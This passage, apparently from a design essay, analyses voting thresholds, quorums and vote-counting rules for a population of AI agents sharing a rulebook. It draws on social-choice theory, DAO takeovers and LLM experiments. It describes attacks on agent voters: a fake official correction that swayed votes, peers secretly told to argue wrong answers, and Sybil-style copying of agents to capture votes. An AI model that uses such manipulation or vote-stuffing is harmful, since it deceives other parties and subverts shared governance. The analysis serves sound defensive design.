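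False information can sway votes just as strongly. Rehm searched for a message that would make the model Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when fish were plentiful. The search produced a fake official correction with false claims that fish were scarce and that the victim had agreed to leave. Approvals rose from 3 to 37 out of 40 ballots. A ballot should therefore keep the proposer's case separate from the facts, and voters need a reliable way to tell which parts come from the system.

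Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *NomicLaw*, studied the arguments agents make when nobody tells them what to want. They gave language models four dilemmas about regulating AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The rules never took effect, but the author of the winning one got 10 points, and a tie gave each agent 5 points.

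Most justifications appealed to fairness, many of the rest appealed to legality, and fewer than 5% rested mainly on costs and benefits. If nearly every proposer claims fairness, the claim does little to help voters choose. In groups of ten different models, an agent's reason for its vote had the same theme as its proposal in only 27% to 44% of rounds, depending on the model. Some of this mismatch is natural, since agents were often voting for another agent's rule, but it suggests that a written justification is a poor guide to how its author will vote.

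Agents voted for themselves much more often in groups of copies of the same model than in mixed groups. In groups of five copies, Llama 2 chose its own proposal 87% of the time and Qwen 3 did so 74% of the time. In the mixed groups, no model exceeded 44%. Hota and Jokinen attribute the difference to the variety of models, but the mixed groups also had ten agents instead of five, which lowers the chance of a self-vote under random voting from 20% to 10%. The scoring also encouraged self-votes, because five agents that all voted for themselves tied and got 5 points each, while an agent that helped a rival win got nothing.

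Barring authors from voting on their own proposals would remove one biased vote per proposal. This would change very little for the ten firms, since an author from the largest firm has 29 colleagues who can still vote.

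## Majority, supermajority or unanimity

After testing, a proposal goes to a vote. In the hundred-agent example, changing an ordinary rule takes 51 votes and changing a protected one takes 67. Both thresholds are conventional, and there is no special reason to think either is right. Economists have studied the choice of threshold since the 1960s, and political scientists have counted how often countries with easy and hard procedures amend their constitutions. There is less evidence from language models, and it is more recent.

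### Being outvoted and failing to agree

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked which threshold people would choose before they knew which votes they would win. They weighed two costs. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions that others pass against its wishes. These fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, because any member who stands to lose can block the decision. Decision costs are the time and effort that agreement takes. These rise with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity, where each of the last few holdouts can demand a price for its consent. The best threshold k has the lowest total:

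total cost(k) = external costs(k) + decision costs(k)

This sum need not be lowest at a threshold of one half. Buchanan and Tullock treated simple majority as one threshold among many, and they expected a sensible group to use higher ones for decisions that can take a lot from the losers. That supports a higher threshold for penalties than for message formats.

Unanimity is more workable if voters can pay each other. Suppose a higher cap would earn one firm $1,000 and cost another $400. Under unanimity, the first firm can offer the second $500 for its vote, and both come out ahead. Under majority rule, a firm with enough votes doesn't need to pay, and it could even pass a change that earned it $400 and cost the other firm $1,000. That change would fail under unanimity because the first firm wouldn't gain enough to compensate the second. But an agent that can only vote yes or no can't make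 such a deal, so its owner would have to give it authority to pay.

Agents might also need less time and effort than a parliament to reach a decision, since a hundred of them can exchange offers in minutes. Holding out is harder to prevent, because it comes from conflicting interests rather than slow communication.

### Five voters, then a hundred

The trade-off appears even when voters want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Suppose five voters each independently back a harmful change with probability 0.4 and a useful one with probability 0.6. The chance that exactly three back a harmful change is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6², or about 23%. Adding the chances of four and five votes gives about a 32% chance that a simple majority passes it.

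| Votes needed | Harmful change passes | Useful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 4 of 5 | 9% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 8% |

Unanimity stops nearly every harmful change, but it also stops 92% of the useful ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to pass a harmful change compared with blocking a useful one. A voter is 1.5 times as likely to vote yes on a useful change as on a harmful one (0.6 divided by 0.4), so each yes vote multiplies the odds that a change is useful by 1.5, and each no vote divides them by 1.5. If useful and harmful proposals are equally common, the odds that a change is useful are 1.5 to 1 after a 3–2 vote in favor and about 3.4 to 1 after a 4–1 vote.

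Four of five is therefore the better threshold only if passing a harmful change is more than 1.5 times as bad as losing a useful one. Unanimity is better only if passing a harmful change is more than 3.4 times as bad. For changes to the size of the cap in Rule 12, the ratio is probably below both figures, since the agents can lower a bad cap at the next vote. The ratio could easily exceed both for a change that nobody can reverse.

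The same fractions have very different effects in a larger group. With a hundred independent voters and the same probabilities, a threshold of 51 passes about 2% of harmful changes and 97% of useful ones. At 67, fewer than one harmful change in a million passes, but only 9% of useful ones do, because a useful change attracts about 60 votes on average. Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 would therefore block nearly all of the remaining 2% of harmful changes, but also most of the changes that would improve the group's rules.

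Real groups of agents are much less reliable than these hundred voters, because copies of one model don't judge independently. Agents also have different interests when they vote on real proposals, so an agent that votes to lift the cap because its firm needs more computing time hasn't made an error.

### When the voters want different things

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested voting among parties that share one decision model, where each party knows of cases the others can't see. Under a two-of-three majority, an edit that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, so the model switched back and forth between them and the last edit stood.

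Unanimity also let a party that was wrong block a correct fix. When two of the three parties had conflicting requirements, the only limit all three accepted encroached on a range where one of them had no data, so that party could not see the harm. In a related test, a company declared a false value for its own exception, and no other company used its private veto against the edit because even the false value was better than leaving the model unchanged.

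The researchers resolved these conflicts by upholding a veto only if an outside tester had remeasured the disputed cases, which meant disclosing between 1 and 13 records. Their simulated tester was always right, so the method could hardly fail. Still, the principle would suit the ten firms. A firm that blocked a new cap because the cap would delay its jobs could let the operator check a few of those jobs.

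Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity removes external costs also assumes that voters recognise a loss and vote against it, which language models don't always do. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) sets up a game in which three model representatives vote on a plan, each instructed to maximise its own constituency's payoff. The study records "harmful exclusion" when the adopted plan leaves any constituency worse off than the fallback, and it counts votes as cast, even those against the voter's own interest. Under unanimity, this can happen only if a representative votes for its own side's loss, as some agents in Rehm's fishery did when they approved their own removal.

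Models also differ greatly in how readily they agree. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) cast models as jurors, each with a character profile that included an occupation and biases. Of 18 deliberations, 17 ended with a hung jury. An instruction to keep an open mind raised the average number of vote changes among juries run on Llama 4 Scout from two to six per deliberation, but all three of those juries still hung.

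By contrast, in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of groups of agents without such characters were unanimous after twelve turns of debate, depending on the model, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. This agreement was weak evidence, because after three turns on contested questions the debaters were equivalent to only 1.15 to 1.33 independent voters.

These experiments used different tasks and models, so the contrast only suggests that agents' instructions affect how hard it is to reach unanimity more than the number of agents does. A team of identical agents may reach a unanimous vote easily, and that vote may mean little. Agents instructed to defend the interests of ten different firms may hardly ever reach one.

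### Thresholds that would survive their own vote

If agents can amend the voting threshold, even a well-chosen one may not last. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a voting rule self-stable if a group voting under it would not replace it, and they argue that only self-stable rules endure.

In their model, n voters decide between the status quo and a change, and the change passes if at least s of them support it. Voter i favours a change with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The voter gets 1 if the outcome matches its preference and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected utility under threshold s is therefore:

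Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 others favour the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 others favour it)

Threshold s is self-stable if, for every other threshold s′, fewer than s voters have Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s).

Voters compare thresholds before they know which changes they will favour. Once they know, a vote on the threshold makes no difference to the result. If a change needs s votes, supporters with at least s votes can pass it directly, and supporters with fewer can't lower s either. This holds only when changing the threshold also takes s votes.

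Each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voters who are more likely to favour change prefer lower thresholds, but the preference depends on how a voter's probability of favouring change, pᵢ, compares with the rest of the group's. Barbera and Jackson's first theorem covers a group in which everyone has the same pᵢ. Simple majority is then the only self-stable rule if n is odd, while a threshold of exactly half the votes is also self-stable if n is even.

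This is true even if every voter opposes 99% of changes and might therefore be expected to want a high threshold. A threshold matters only when the group splits. In any split between otherwise identical voters, each is more likely to be on the larger side, so each wants the larger side to win.

### Six eager agents and four cautious ones

Barbera and Jackson also work through an example with ten voters. Four cautious voters each favour a change with probability 0.01, and six eager voters each favour it with probability 0.99. The eager voters' favourite threshold is 4 votes. If only three voters support a change, all three are probably eager, so any given eager voter has slightly less than an even chance of being one of them and would rather the change failed. If four support it, that chance is nearly two in three, and the eager voter would rather the change passed. By similar reasoning, the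 cautious voters' favourite threshold is 8.

A simple majority here is six votes, and it is not self-stable, because the six eager voters can lower the threshold to 4. The four cautious voters can then raise it to 8. The eager voters would want to lower it again but would be two votes short, so their first change would have left them with a higher threshold than they started with. Only thresholds of 7 and 8 are self-stable.

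Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another example, three of five voters favour a change with probability 1/2, one with probability 3/8 and one with probability 3/16. Their favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

| Current threshold | Who wants to change it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five voters | Rises |
| 2 | The two most cautious voters | Rises to 3 |
| 3 | The three voters with probability 1/2 | Falls to 2 |
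| 4 | Everyone except the most cautious voter | Falls to 3 |
| 5 | All five voters | Falls |

Such a group could switch between 2 and 3 forever. Barbera and Jackson's second theorem limits how common the problem is:

- If the median of the voters' favourite thresholds is a simple majority or higher, that median is self-stable.
- If a group has no self-stable threshold, its mirror image, with each pᵢ replaced by 1 − pᵢ, has one.
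- A group with only two types of voter always has at least one.
- If each voter who leans towards change has a counterpart leaning equally far the other way, simple majority is self-stable.

By the third theorem, a self-stable threshold always exists if a group rules out thresholds below a simple majority. It is the median of the voters' favourites among the thresholds that remain. The hundred agents could include such a floor in their locked tier and would lose little, because a threshold below half lets one half of an evenly split group pass a change and the other half then reverse it.

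The model makes the simplifying assumption that a voter who wants a change cares as much about the result as a voter who opposes it. But an agent that would lose its firm's computing time may care far more than one that would gain a few minutes. The model also assumes that votes are independent. If all the voters always agreed, every threshold would give the same result, and they would have no reason to amend the threshold.

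### A separate threshold for amending the threshold

Many constitutions use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson write such a constitution as a pair (s, S), where s is the number of votes needed for an ordinary decision and S is the number needed to replace s. The constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than S voters prefer s′ to s.

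Their fourth theorem proves that every group has a self-stable pair of thresholds, one for ordinary votes and one, S, for amending the first. Simple majority for ordinary votes is self-stable if amending it takes unanimity. At least one voter always wants a threshold no higher than a majority and at least one wants a threshold no lower, so at least one voter opposes any change. The median of the voters' favourite thresholds for ordinary votes is also self-stable with any S of a simple majority or more.

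The familiar combination of a simple majority for ordinary votes and two-thirds for amendments offers no such guarantee. Suppose the group of ten instead has seven eager voters and three cautious ones, and the eager voters again prefer a threshold of 4. Ordinary decisions take 6 votes and amendments take 7, so the eager voters have enough votes to lower the ordinary threshold from 6 to 4. With a floor of 6, the ordinary threshold would already be as low as the rules allow.

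Trouble is even more likely when changing a threshold takes fewer votes than the threshold itself requires. Barbera and Jackson give an example from California, where school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote but a ballot proposition could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55%, but passed with only 53.4%, less than the new threshold.

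Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts that separate thresholds protect much, because the ordinary rule usually controls budgets, appointments and emergency decisions, and whoever controls those can make the higher rule ineffective. The hundred agents could face this problem if 51 of them appointed the programs that count votes. Gafni makes an exception for constitutions carefully built to prevent it, so the objection supports protecting the vote counter and its budget along with the threshold.

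Gafni also notes that DAOs, the organisations that motivate the paper, rarely use separate thresholds. This explains the choice of model, but it doesn't show that DAOs are right to omit them.

### How five voters become three

The larger difference between the two papers is what voters may change. Barbera and Jackson count every voter equally and let voters change only the threshold. Gafni lets a group adopt rules that give some members more weight than others, or no weight at all. A rule is self-maintaining if the group, voting under that rule, would reject every alternative.

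Suppose five agents vote by simple majority, and each is independently equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. Each agent gets its way about 69% of the time. If three of them pass a rule that only those three may vote, each of the three gets its way 75% of the time, while the two excluded agents drop to 50%. The three gain from this rule and have enough votes to pass it, so simple majority voting among all five does not last.

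Two of the remaining three could then require that both of them agree to any change. They would still get their way 75% of the time, so they would neither gain nor lose. They would also lose nothing by moving to a rule that let either of them pass a proposal alone, but under that rule either one could make itself the only voter and get its way every time.

Gafni proves a general version for simple games, voting rules where extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous group always gets what it wants. If voters are independent and equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, and indifferent voters may vote for a replacement rule, dictatorship is the only simple game that is self-maintaining.

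The conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Gafni also finds that nearly every reasonable rule is self-maintaining under some shared belief about future votes. Few are self-maintaining under every such belief if indifferent voters keep the current rule. Among rules that give each voter a weight and set a threshold for the total, those that meet this stricter test are the ones in which no winning group needs more than two members.

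The basic model also assumes short-sighted voters. In the example, the third agent should see that the method it used to exclude two others could soon be used against it. Gafni considers voters who look ahead as well. With such voters, a harmful rule can last because every group that could replace it fears what would follow. Language models can reason this way, but it isn't safe to assume they will. In Artikis's scripted run, subject 2 helped lower a threshold and lost its place in the queue as a result.

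Gafni describes Barbera and Jackson's first theorem as showing that simple majority is the only stable rule when a single threshold governs everything. The original paper proves this only for voters who are equally likely to favour change, as the group of ten shows. Together, the two papers strengthen the case for locking the definition of a voter. A floor is enough to guarantee that some threshold is stable if agents can amend only the threshold, but if they can also amend who votes, a stable threshold does not protect agents who can be excluded.

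### How often states amend their constitutions

In theory, a higher threshold should mean fewer amendments. The political scientist Donald Lutz tested this in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), which compared the constitutions of American states and about thirty countries. Lutz split each procedure into steps, such as a vote in a second chamber or a referendum, scored each step for difficulty and added up the scores. Constitutions with higher totals had fewer amendments a year. Longer constitutions had more, presumably because they contain more detail that can go out of date.

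The US Constitution has one of the highest scores. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and only 27 have succeeded in more than two centuries. Its meaning has changed far more often, mainly through the courts. Lutz argued that when a constitution lasts a long time with few amendments, it is probably being revised in some other way. Among agents, the equivalent would be drift in how they interpret the rules. If Rule 12 is too hard to amend, agents may start reading "per day" as "per job" without changing the text.

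A constitution that is too hard to amend may also not last as long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated a typical lifespan of 19 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, but only up to a point. Governments have a reason to replace a constitution they can't amend, but one they can change at will is of little use as a constraint.

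This is an association across countries that differ in many other ways. A peaceful country, for example, may both amend its constitution calmly and keep it for a long time. The mechanism probably still applies to the ten firms, perhaps more strongly, because a firm that can't get a bad rule changed can move its agents to another server, whereas a country needs a political upheaval to replace its constitution.

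In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton questioned how much the procedure matters. They proposed that countries have an amendment culture, a shared attitude to whether amending the constitution is normal. Their proxy for it, how often a country had amended its previous constitution, predicted the current constitution's amendment rate better than the formal difficulty of the procedure did.

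The old rate is only an indirect measure of attitude. A country may amend two constitutions at a similar rate because the same parties, courts and regional disputes persist under both. But a count of votes and chambers leaves out whatever the old rate reflects.

### Why difficulty is hard to measure

Part of the disagreement comes from the indexes used to rank constitutions by how hard they are to amend. Ginsburg and Melton found that different scholars' rankings of the same constitutions agree surprisingly poorly. One reason is that procedures differ in kind, so there is no natural scale for judging whether two-thirds of a parliament is harder to obtain than a simple majority in two successive parliaments with an election in between.

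How hard it is to reach a given fraction also depends on who holds the seats. Hungary's two-thirds requirement stopped restraining the government once Fidesz and its ally held more than two-thirds of the seats.

Amendment rates depend on how many changes people want as well as on how hard those changes are to pass, so comparing rates can't isolate the effect of a voting threshold. Japan and Germany both require a two-thirds vote in each chamber of parliament, and Japan also requires a referendum. Germany amended its Basic Law more than sixty times in the first 75 years, while Japan did not amend its 1947 constitution in the same span. The referendum may explain part of the gap, but Japan's constitution is also much shorter and leaves more to ordinary law, so fewer reforms require an amendment.

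Lutz's index is also partly circular, because it was supposed to explain amendment rates, but Lutz derived its scores for individual steps from how amendments had fared in the American states. The link between difficulty and amendment rates is more persuasive for countries outside that sample. But those countries choose their own procedures, and a country wary of change may both adopt a difficult procedure and propose few amendments.

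Experiments with agents can avoid most of these problems. An operator can copy a population, give every copy the same proposals and vary only the threshold, which political scientists cannot do with a country such as Japan.

### Model size and deadlock

Language models appear to have something like an amendment culture, since they differ widely in how often they approve proposals. In the Emergence World towns, the approval rate was 98% among the Claude agents and about 55% in the mixed town. If ten voters each independently approved 98% of proposals, a unanimity rule would pass 82% of them. With a 55% approval rate, the towns' threshold of seven of ten votes would pass 27%. Real agents influence each other, and the 98% is probably inflated, but the calculation still shows that a unanimity rule for one population can be looser than a 70% rule for another.

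In *Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies* (May 2026), Peter Romero had groups of language models play Suber's game *Nomic* and compared several model sizes from two families. According to PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, the smallest models made few rules. Mid-sized models kept adopting rules, proposed varied amendments and reached a balanced consensus. Larger models often voted restrictively or reached gridlock, especially in groups that mixed model sizes.

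Mixed groups deadlocked under majority voting as well as under unanimity, so lowering the threshold did not prevent deadlock. If most members vote no, an amendment fails even at a threshold of 51%. This fits Ginsburg and Melton's suspicion that the formal procedure is only part of what makes amendment hard.

Adopting more rules does not necessarily mean governing better. A larger model that rejects most proposals might be obstructive, or it might have noticed that the proposals are bad. To tell which, researchers would need to measure whether the rejected amendments would have helped. *Nomic* also rewards opposition once unanimity ends, by giving 10 points to players who vote against a successful proposal. A model that understood the scoring better might vote against proposals more often for that reason alone, although this would not explain deadlock under unanimity.

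Mixing models doesn't always produce deadlock. Agents in the mixed groups that Hota and Jokinen studied often backed rivals' proposals, and the most persuasive models gained an advantage. But each agent had to choose one of several proposals and could not vote no. The hundred agents might get past some deadlocks by first making a similar choice among several new caps, then voting on whether the winner should replace the current one. The final vote would still protect the status quo, but agents that agreed the cap was wrong would no longer split their support among different replacements.

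Before fixing a threshold for Rule 30, the operator could test copies of the population on proposals with known effects, half useful and half harmful. If useful changes usually got about 75 votes and harmful ones about 45, a threshold of 60 would separate them better than 51 or 67. If harmful changes got as many votes as useful ones, no threshold would help, and the agents would need better previews or different voters.

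The operator would have to repeat the test whenever a firm replaced its agents' model. Suppose thirty agents switch from a model that approves nearly everything to one that rejects most proposals. Rule 30 still requires 67 votes, but the other seventy agents must now cast almost all of them.

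## Quorums when voters can be copied or bought

Rule 30 counts only votes in favour, so an agent that doesn't vote has the same effect as one that votes no. Many groups instead compare the yes and no votes and add a quorum, so that a handful of members can't decide for everyone. Depending on its wording, a quorum can give opponents a reason to stay away. A quorum also requires the group to know who its voters are, which is harder when a voter is a program that its owner can copy.

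### Taking part and voting yes

A participation quorum sets how many members must vote, and an approval quorum sets how many must vote yes. Suppose a change needs more yes votes than no votes to pass, and that 45 of the hundred agents support it, 30 oppose it and 25 never vote.

| Quorum | If the opponents vote | If the opponents stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 agents must take part | 45–30, and the change passes | 45–0, and the change fails |
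| 40 agents must vote yes | 45–30, and the change passes | 45–0, and the change passes |

Under the participation quorum, the opponents can defeat the change by staying away, but it passes if they all vote against it. Even a single no vote can make the difference. With 45 votes for and 14 against, the change fails because only 59 agents have voted, but a fifteenth no vote brings turnout to the required 60 and the change passes. AgentCity uses a participation quorum of 60%. An approval quorum removes the incentive to stay away, because a no vote can never help a change pass.

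Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, has an approval quorum. A proposal passes only if it wins a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour, with one vote for each COMP token. In July 2024 one proposal received about 119,000 votes for and 579,000 against. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records the result as "Quorum not reached", although members had cast almost 700,000 votes.

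The drawback of an approval quorum is that a popular change can fail because supporters are absent. If a server fault keeps 20 of the 45 supporters from voting, the change gets 25 votes and fails. Wrongly rejecting a change is usually safer than wrongly adopting one, since the old rule stays and the agents can vote again, but it is less safe when the old rule is causing harm.

### A thousand copies of one voter

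In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Faking a human voter takes some effort, but an owner can create another agent by running the same program again.

Suppose the largest of the ten firms runs 30 of the hundred agents, the second runs 21, seven run 6 each and one runs 7. A firm with 6 agents wants to lift the cap in Rule 12. Because Rule 30 requires a fixed 51 votes, the firm needs to start only 45 copies. If the rule required more than half of all agents, the firm would need 89 copies, since each copy also adds to the total. With a thousand copies, it would hold 1,006 of 1,100 votes, enough for a nine-tenths majority. The copies would only have to vote, so they could be cheap to run.

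This can be a problem even if nobody cheats. A firm with more work will start more agents, and if each agent has one vote, the firm also gains power over the shared budget. The ten firms could count votes in other ways, but each method has its own weakness.

| Votes go to | Result among the hundred agents | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | The two largest firms have 51 votes and can pass any ordinary change | Start more agents |
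| Each owner | Six firms with 36 agents can outvote four firms with 64 | Register subsidiaries |
| Each model family | One agent on a rare model can equal sixty on a common one | Switch an agent to a rare model, or rename a model |
| Stake | The firms that pay most decide | Buy or borrow stake |
| Reputation | The agents with the best records decide | Collect easy successes, then use the votes |

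With one vote per owner, a firm gains no votes by copying its agents. It would need nine subsidiaries to win a majority of firms by itself, and registering companies takes time, costs money and leaves records. The other firms could also refuse to admit the subsidiaries, provided someone checks who owns each applicant. Each firm could still use its agents' experience by letting them decide how to cast its vote. But a firm with 30 agents may not accept the same say as a firm with 6.

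Giving each model family one vote would stop sixty copies of one model from counting as sixty opinions. But if 60 agents run on one model, 25 on a second, 14 on a third and one on a fourth, that last agent would hold a quarter of the votes. Its owner could have gained them by moving one agent to an obscure model, or by slightly retraining an open model and renaming it. Model names also don't reliably show how similar models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models with different version numbers and sizes gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Family voting also combines the votes of agents whose owners want opposite things, so it is badly suited to deciding who gets computing time.

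Stake means money that a firm has paid or deposited. If votes are proportional to money, a firm gains no votes by splitting $1,000 among a hundred copies. Some designs limit rich members by giving each account the square root of its tokens in votes. An account with 100 tokens then has 10 votes, but its owner can get 100 votes by splitting the tokens among 100 accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) takes its title from this effect. Among the ten firms, stake voting would give the most power to those that spend the most, which are probably the firms that Rule 12 most needs to restrain.

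Votes based on reputation would depend on an agent's past work, such as the number of jobs it has finished. New copies would start with no reputation, but agents could raise their scores by doing easy jobs or praising each other. Agents with more computing time also finish more jobs, which would give them more votes to secure still more computing time. When a firm replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's record still describes the old model.

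For the hundred agents, I would combine two of these counts.

A change would need a majority of the agents and at least six of the ten firms. Neither the two largest firms nor six small ones could then pass a change alone. A firm could still start enough copies of its agents to block every change, so the rulebook would also have to limit how many agent votes one firm can cast.

### Low turnout and Build Finance

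DAOs mostly weight votes by tokens held, and few of their members vote. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found that on four platforms a typical proposal drew votes from about 5% of the tokens, and that the three or four largest voters usually held a majority of the votes cast. On such a platform, a buyer with slightly more than 5% of the tokens could outvote everyone who normally takes part. A takeover may not even require a purchase, because Feichtinger and colleagues found that many DAOs have large holders who could take control if they became active.

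Many DAOs determine who can vote by taking a snapshot, a record of every member's tokens at a set moment, and using it for the whole vote. Without one, a member could vote, send the tokens to another account and vote again. A snapshot taken before a proposal becomes public also stops people from buying votes in response to it. Compound takes its snapshot after a two-day review period, which leaves time to buy votes. The hundred agents could use a list of voters from the day before each proposal, which would exclude copies started later but not those started months earlier.

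A single token holder took control of Build Finance, a DAO that funded blockchain projects, in February 2022. The Block's *Build Finance DAO suffers 'hostile governance takeover,' loses $470,000* (2022) describes how a moderator warned members about a proposal that would let one person create tokens at will. That proposal failed. The attacker apparently moved tokens to another account and tried again, and this time the bot that announced new proposals did not announce it. The second proposal passed on 10 February.

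According to the blog post *Who Controls a DAO?*, voting lasted 24 hours and the result was 5,000 to 0, a turnout of less than 4% of the 130,000 tokens issued. The attacker created 1.1 million new tokens, used them to drain the DAO's token pools on two exchanges, and then took more from the treasury. The loss was about $470,000.

An approval quorum of 10% would have stopped this attack. The post recommends going further and counting every absent voter as a vote for the status quo, as Rule 30 does. Agents may be more diligent voters than people, but the software that notifies them of a vote can fail, just as the bot did. Voting should therefore open only after every firm has confirmed that its agents received the ballot.

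### Compound Proposal 289

A group of buyers won a vote at Compound even though it had an approval quorum, a snapshot and members who saw the danger coming. In May 2024, a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 92,000 COMP from the treasury into goldCOMP, an investment product they had created. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, reports that a security adviser had by then traced about 325,000 COMP that had moved in a similar pattern from an exchange to new voting addresses.

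The proposal that missed the quorum in July was the group's second attempt. alextnetto.eth and colleagues suspect the group was testing how many votes its opponents could raise. The next day the group filed Proposal 289, which asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Opposing votes had risen by about 55,000 since the previous attempt and supporting votes by about 564,000.

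Low turnout made the takeover affordable, but turnout in this vote was unusually high. Members cast 1.3 million votes, about 13% of all COMP. *Renewing the Compound Governance Working Group (GWG)*, by PGov, Doo_StableLab and AranaDigital, gives an average of 508,000 for the first half of 2024. A quorum of 700,000 would have blocked Proposal 289, but also most of the DAO's ordinary business. Even with a quorum of 400,000, about 8% of proposals had failed to reach it over roughly a year.

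Buying votes was also cheaper than the price of the tokens suggests. The group held about 6% of all COMP, worth roughly $29 million at the time, but it still owned those tokens after the vote. COMP's price fell by nearly 7% in a day, which gave the group a paper loss of about $2 million. A stake deters abuse only if the abuser stands to lose it. Feichtinger and colleagues note that such takeovers are most attractive when a DAO's treasury is worth a lot compared with the tokens needed to control it.

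People disagree about whether this was an attack. Humpy denied trying to steal anything and pointed to a contract that limited what the group could do with the money. Critics replied that the DAO could not get its tokens back unless the group's account released them. The transfer would also have raised the group's share of the votes to about 11%.

An opponent filed a counter-proposal within an hour of the result. Its snapshot would come shortly before the treasury could pay out, so the group could not use the new tokens to defeat it. The sides reached a deal two days after the vote, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024). The group cancelled Proposal 289 before any money moved. In return, Compound's growth team proposed a product that would pay 30% of newly generated reserves to members who locked up their COMP, in proportion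 to their holdings. That product still needed its own vote.

The deal protected the treasury, but it also offered a large holder a new source of income for giving up a disputed win. Compound later lent the voting power of 250,000 COMP to eight active participants, and average turnout rose to 713,000. The higher turnout makes a repeat more expensive. The ten firms would face a similar danger if one of them quietly bought others' stakes until it could vote itself a larger share of the budget.

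### A hundred voters worth two

Even if nobody copies or buys votes, a hundred agents may provide very little independent judgement. Correlated voters tend to err together, for instance because they run the same model. If n voters have an average pairwise correlation of r, they carry about as much information as this number of independent voters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics. If one vote has variance v, the average of n correlated votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), while the average of k independent votes has variance v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number.

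With a correlation of 0.5, one hundred voters count as 100 / 50.5, or about two independent voters. Ten voters count as 1.8, so the other ninety add less than 0.2. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many voters join.

The chance that a change passes depends on how the voters' errors coincide, so the effective number of voters isn't enough to determine it. The hundred voters described earlier each back a harmful change with probability 0.4 and a useful one with probability 0.6. If they all follow one shared judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the correlation between any two votes is 0.5.

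| Votes needed | Type of change | Independent voters | Correlation of 0.5 | Voters who always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Harmful | 2% | 21% | 40% |
| 67 | Harmful | Almost 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 51 | Useful | 97% | 79% | 60% |
| 67 | Useful | 9% | 35% | 60% |

A supermajority protects against mistakes voters make independently but does very little about mistakes they share. Voters who always agree pass a harmful change as often as a single voter would, whatever the threshold. With a correlation of 0.5, raising the threshold from 51 to 67 hardly reduces the harmful changes that pass, but blocks more than half of the useful ones that would have passed.

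### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can also become correlated by watching each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, showed each agent a list of the others' choices between two options that had nothing to distinguish them, then asked it to choose. The chance of picking the first option roughly followed this curve:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

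Here m is the first option's lead, as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If 60 of 100 agents back the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent with a β of 3.75 also chooses it about 82% of the time. Each agent that does so increases the lead the next agent sees.

The more capable models followed the majority more strongly, although for most models this tendency weakened as groups grew. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Following the majority was also reasonable here, since neither option was better. An agent that does the same when voting on an amendment may be discarding a good reason to object.

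Agents can converge without seeing the whole group's choices. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. The agents gain points if the words match, lose points if they don't, and remember only their last five encounters. For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference, yet their groups favoured one word, and larger groups did so more reliably.

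| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Groups sometimes went against their members' individual preferences. With another pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The game rewarded matching and had no right answer, so it differs from a vote on whether a rule is good. But it suggests that a trial with five agents may not predict what a hundred will choose.

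*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used questions that had right answers. One agent read the answers and reasoning of five peers, some of them secretly instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Coordinated deception is a harsher test than honest disagreement, but a firm with thirty agents could easily organise it.

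Debate among copies does not reliably restore variety in their answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to thirty copies of a small Qwen model answer questions, read all the others' answers and revise their own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, the final answers of thirty agents had about as much variety as 1.2 independent answers. The copies had agreed almost completely before the debate started, so debate was not the main cause.

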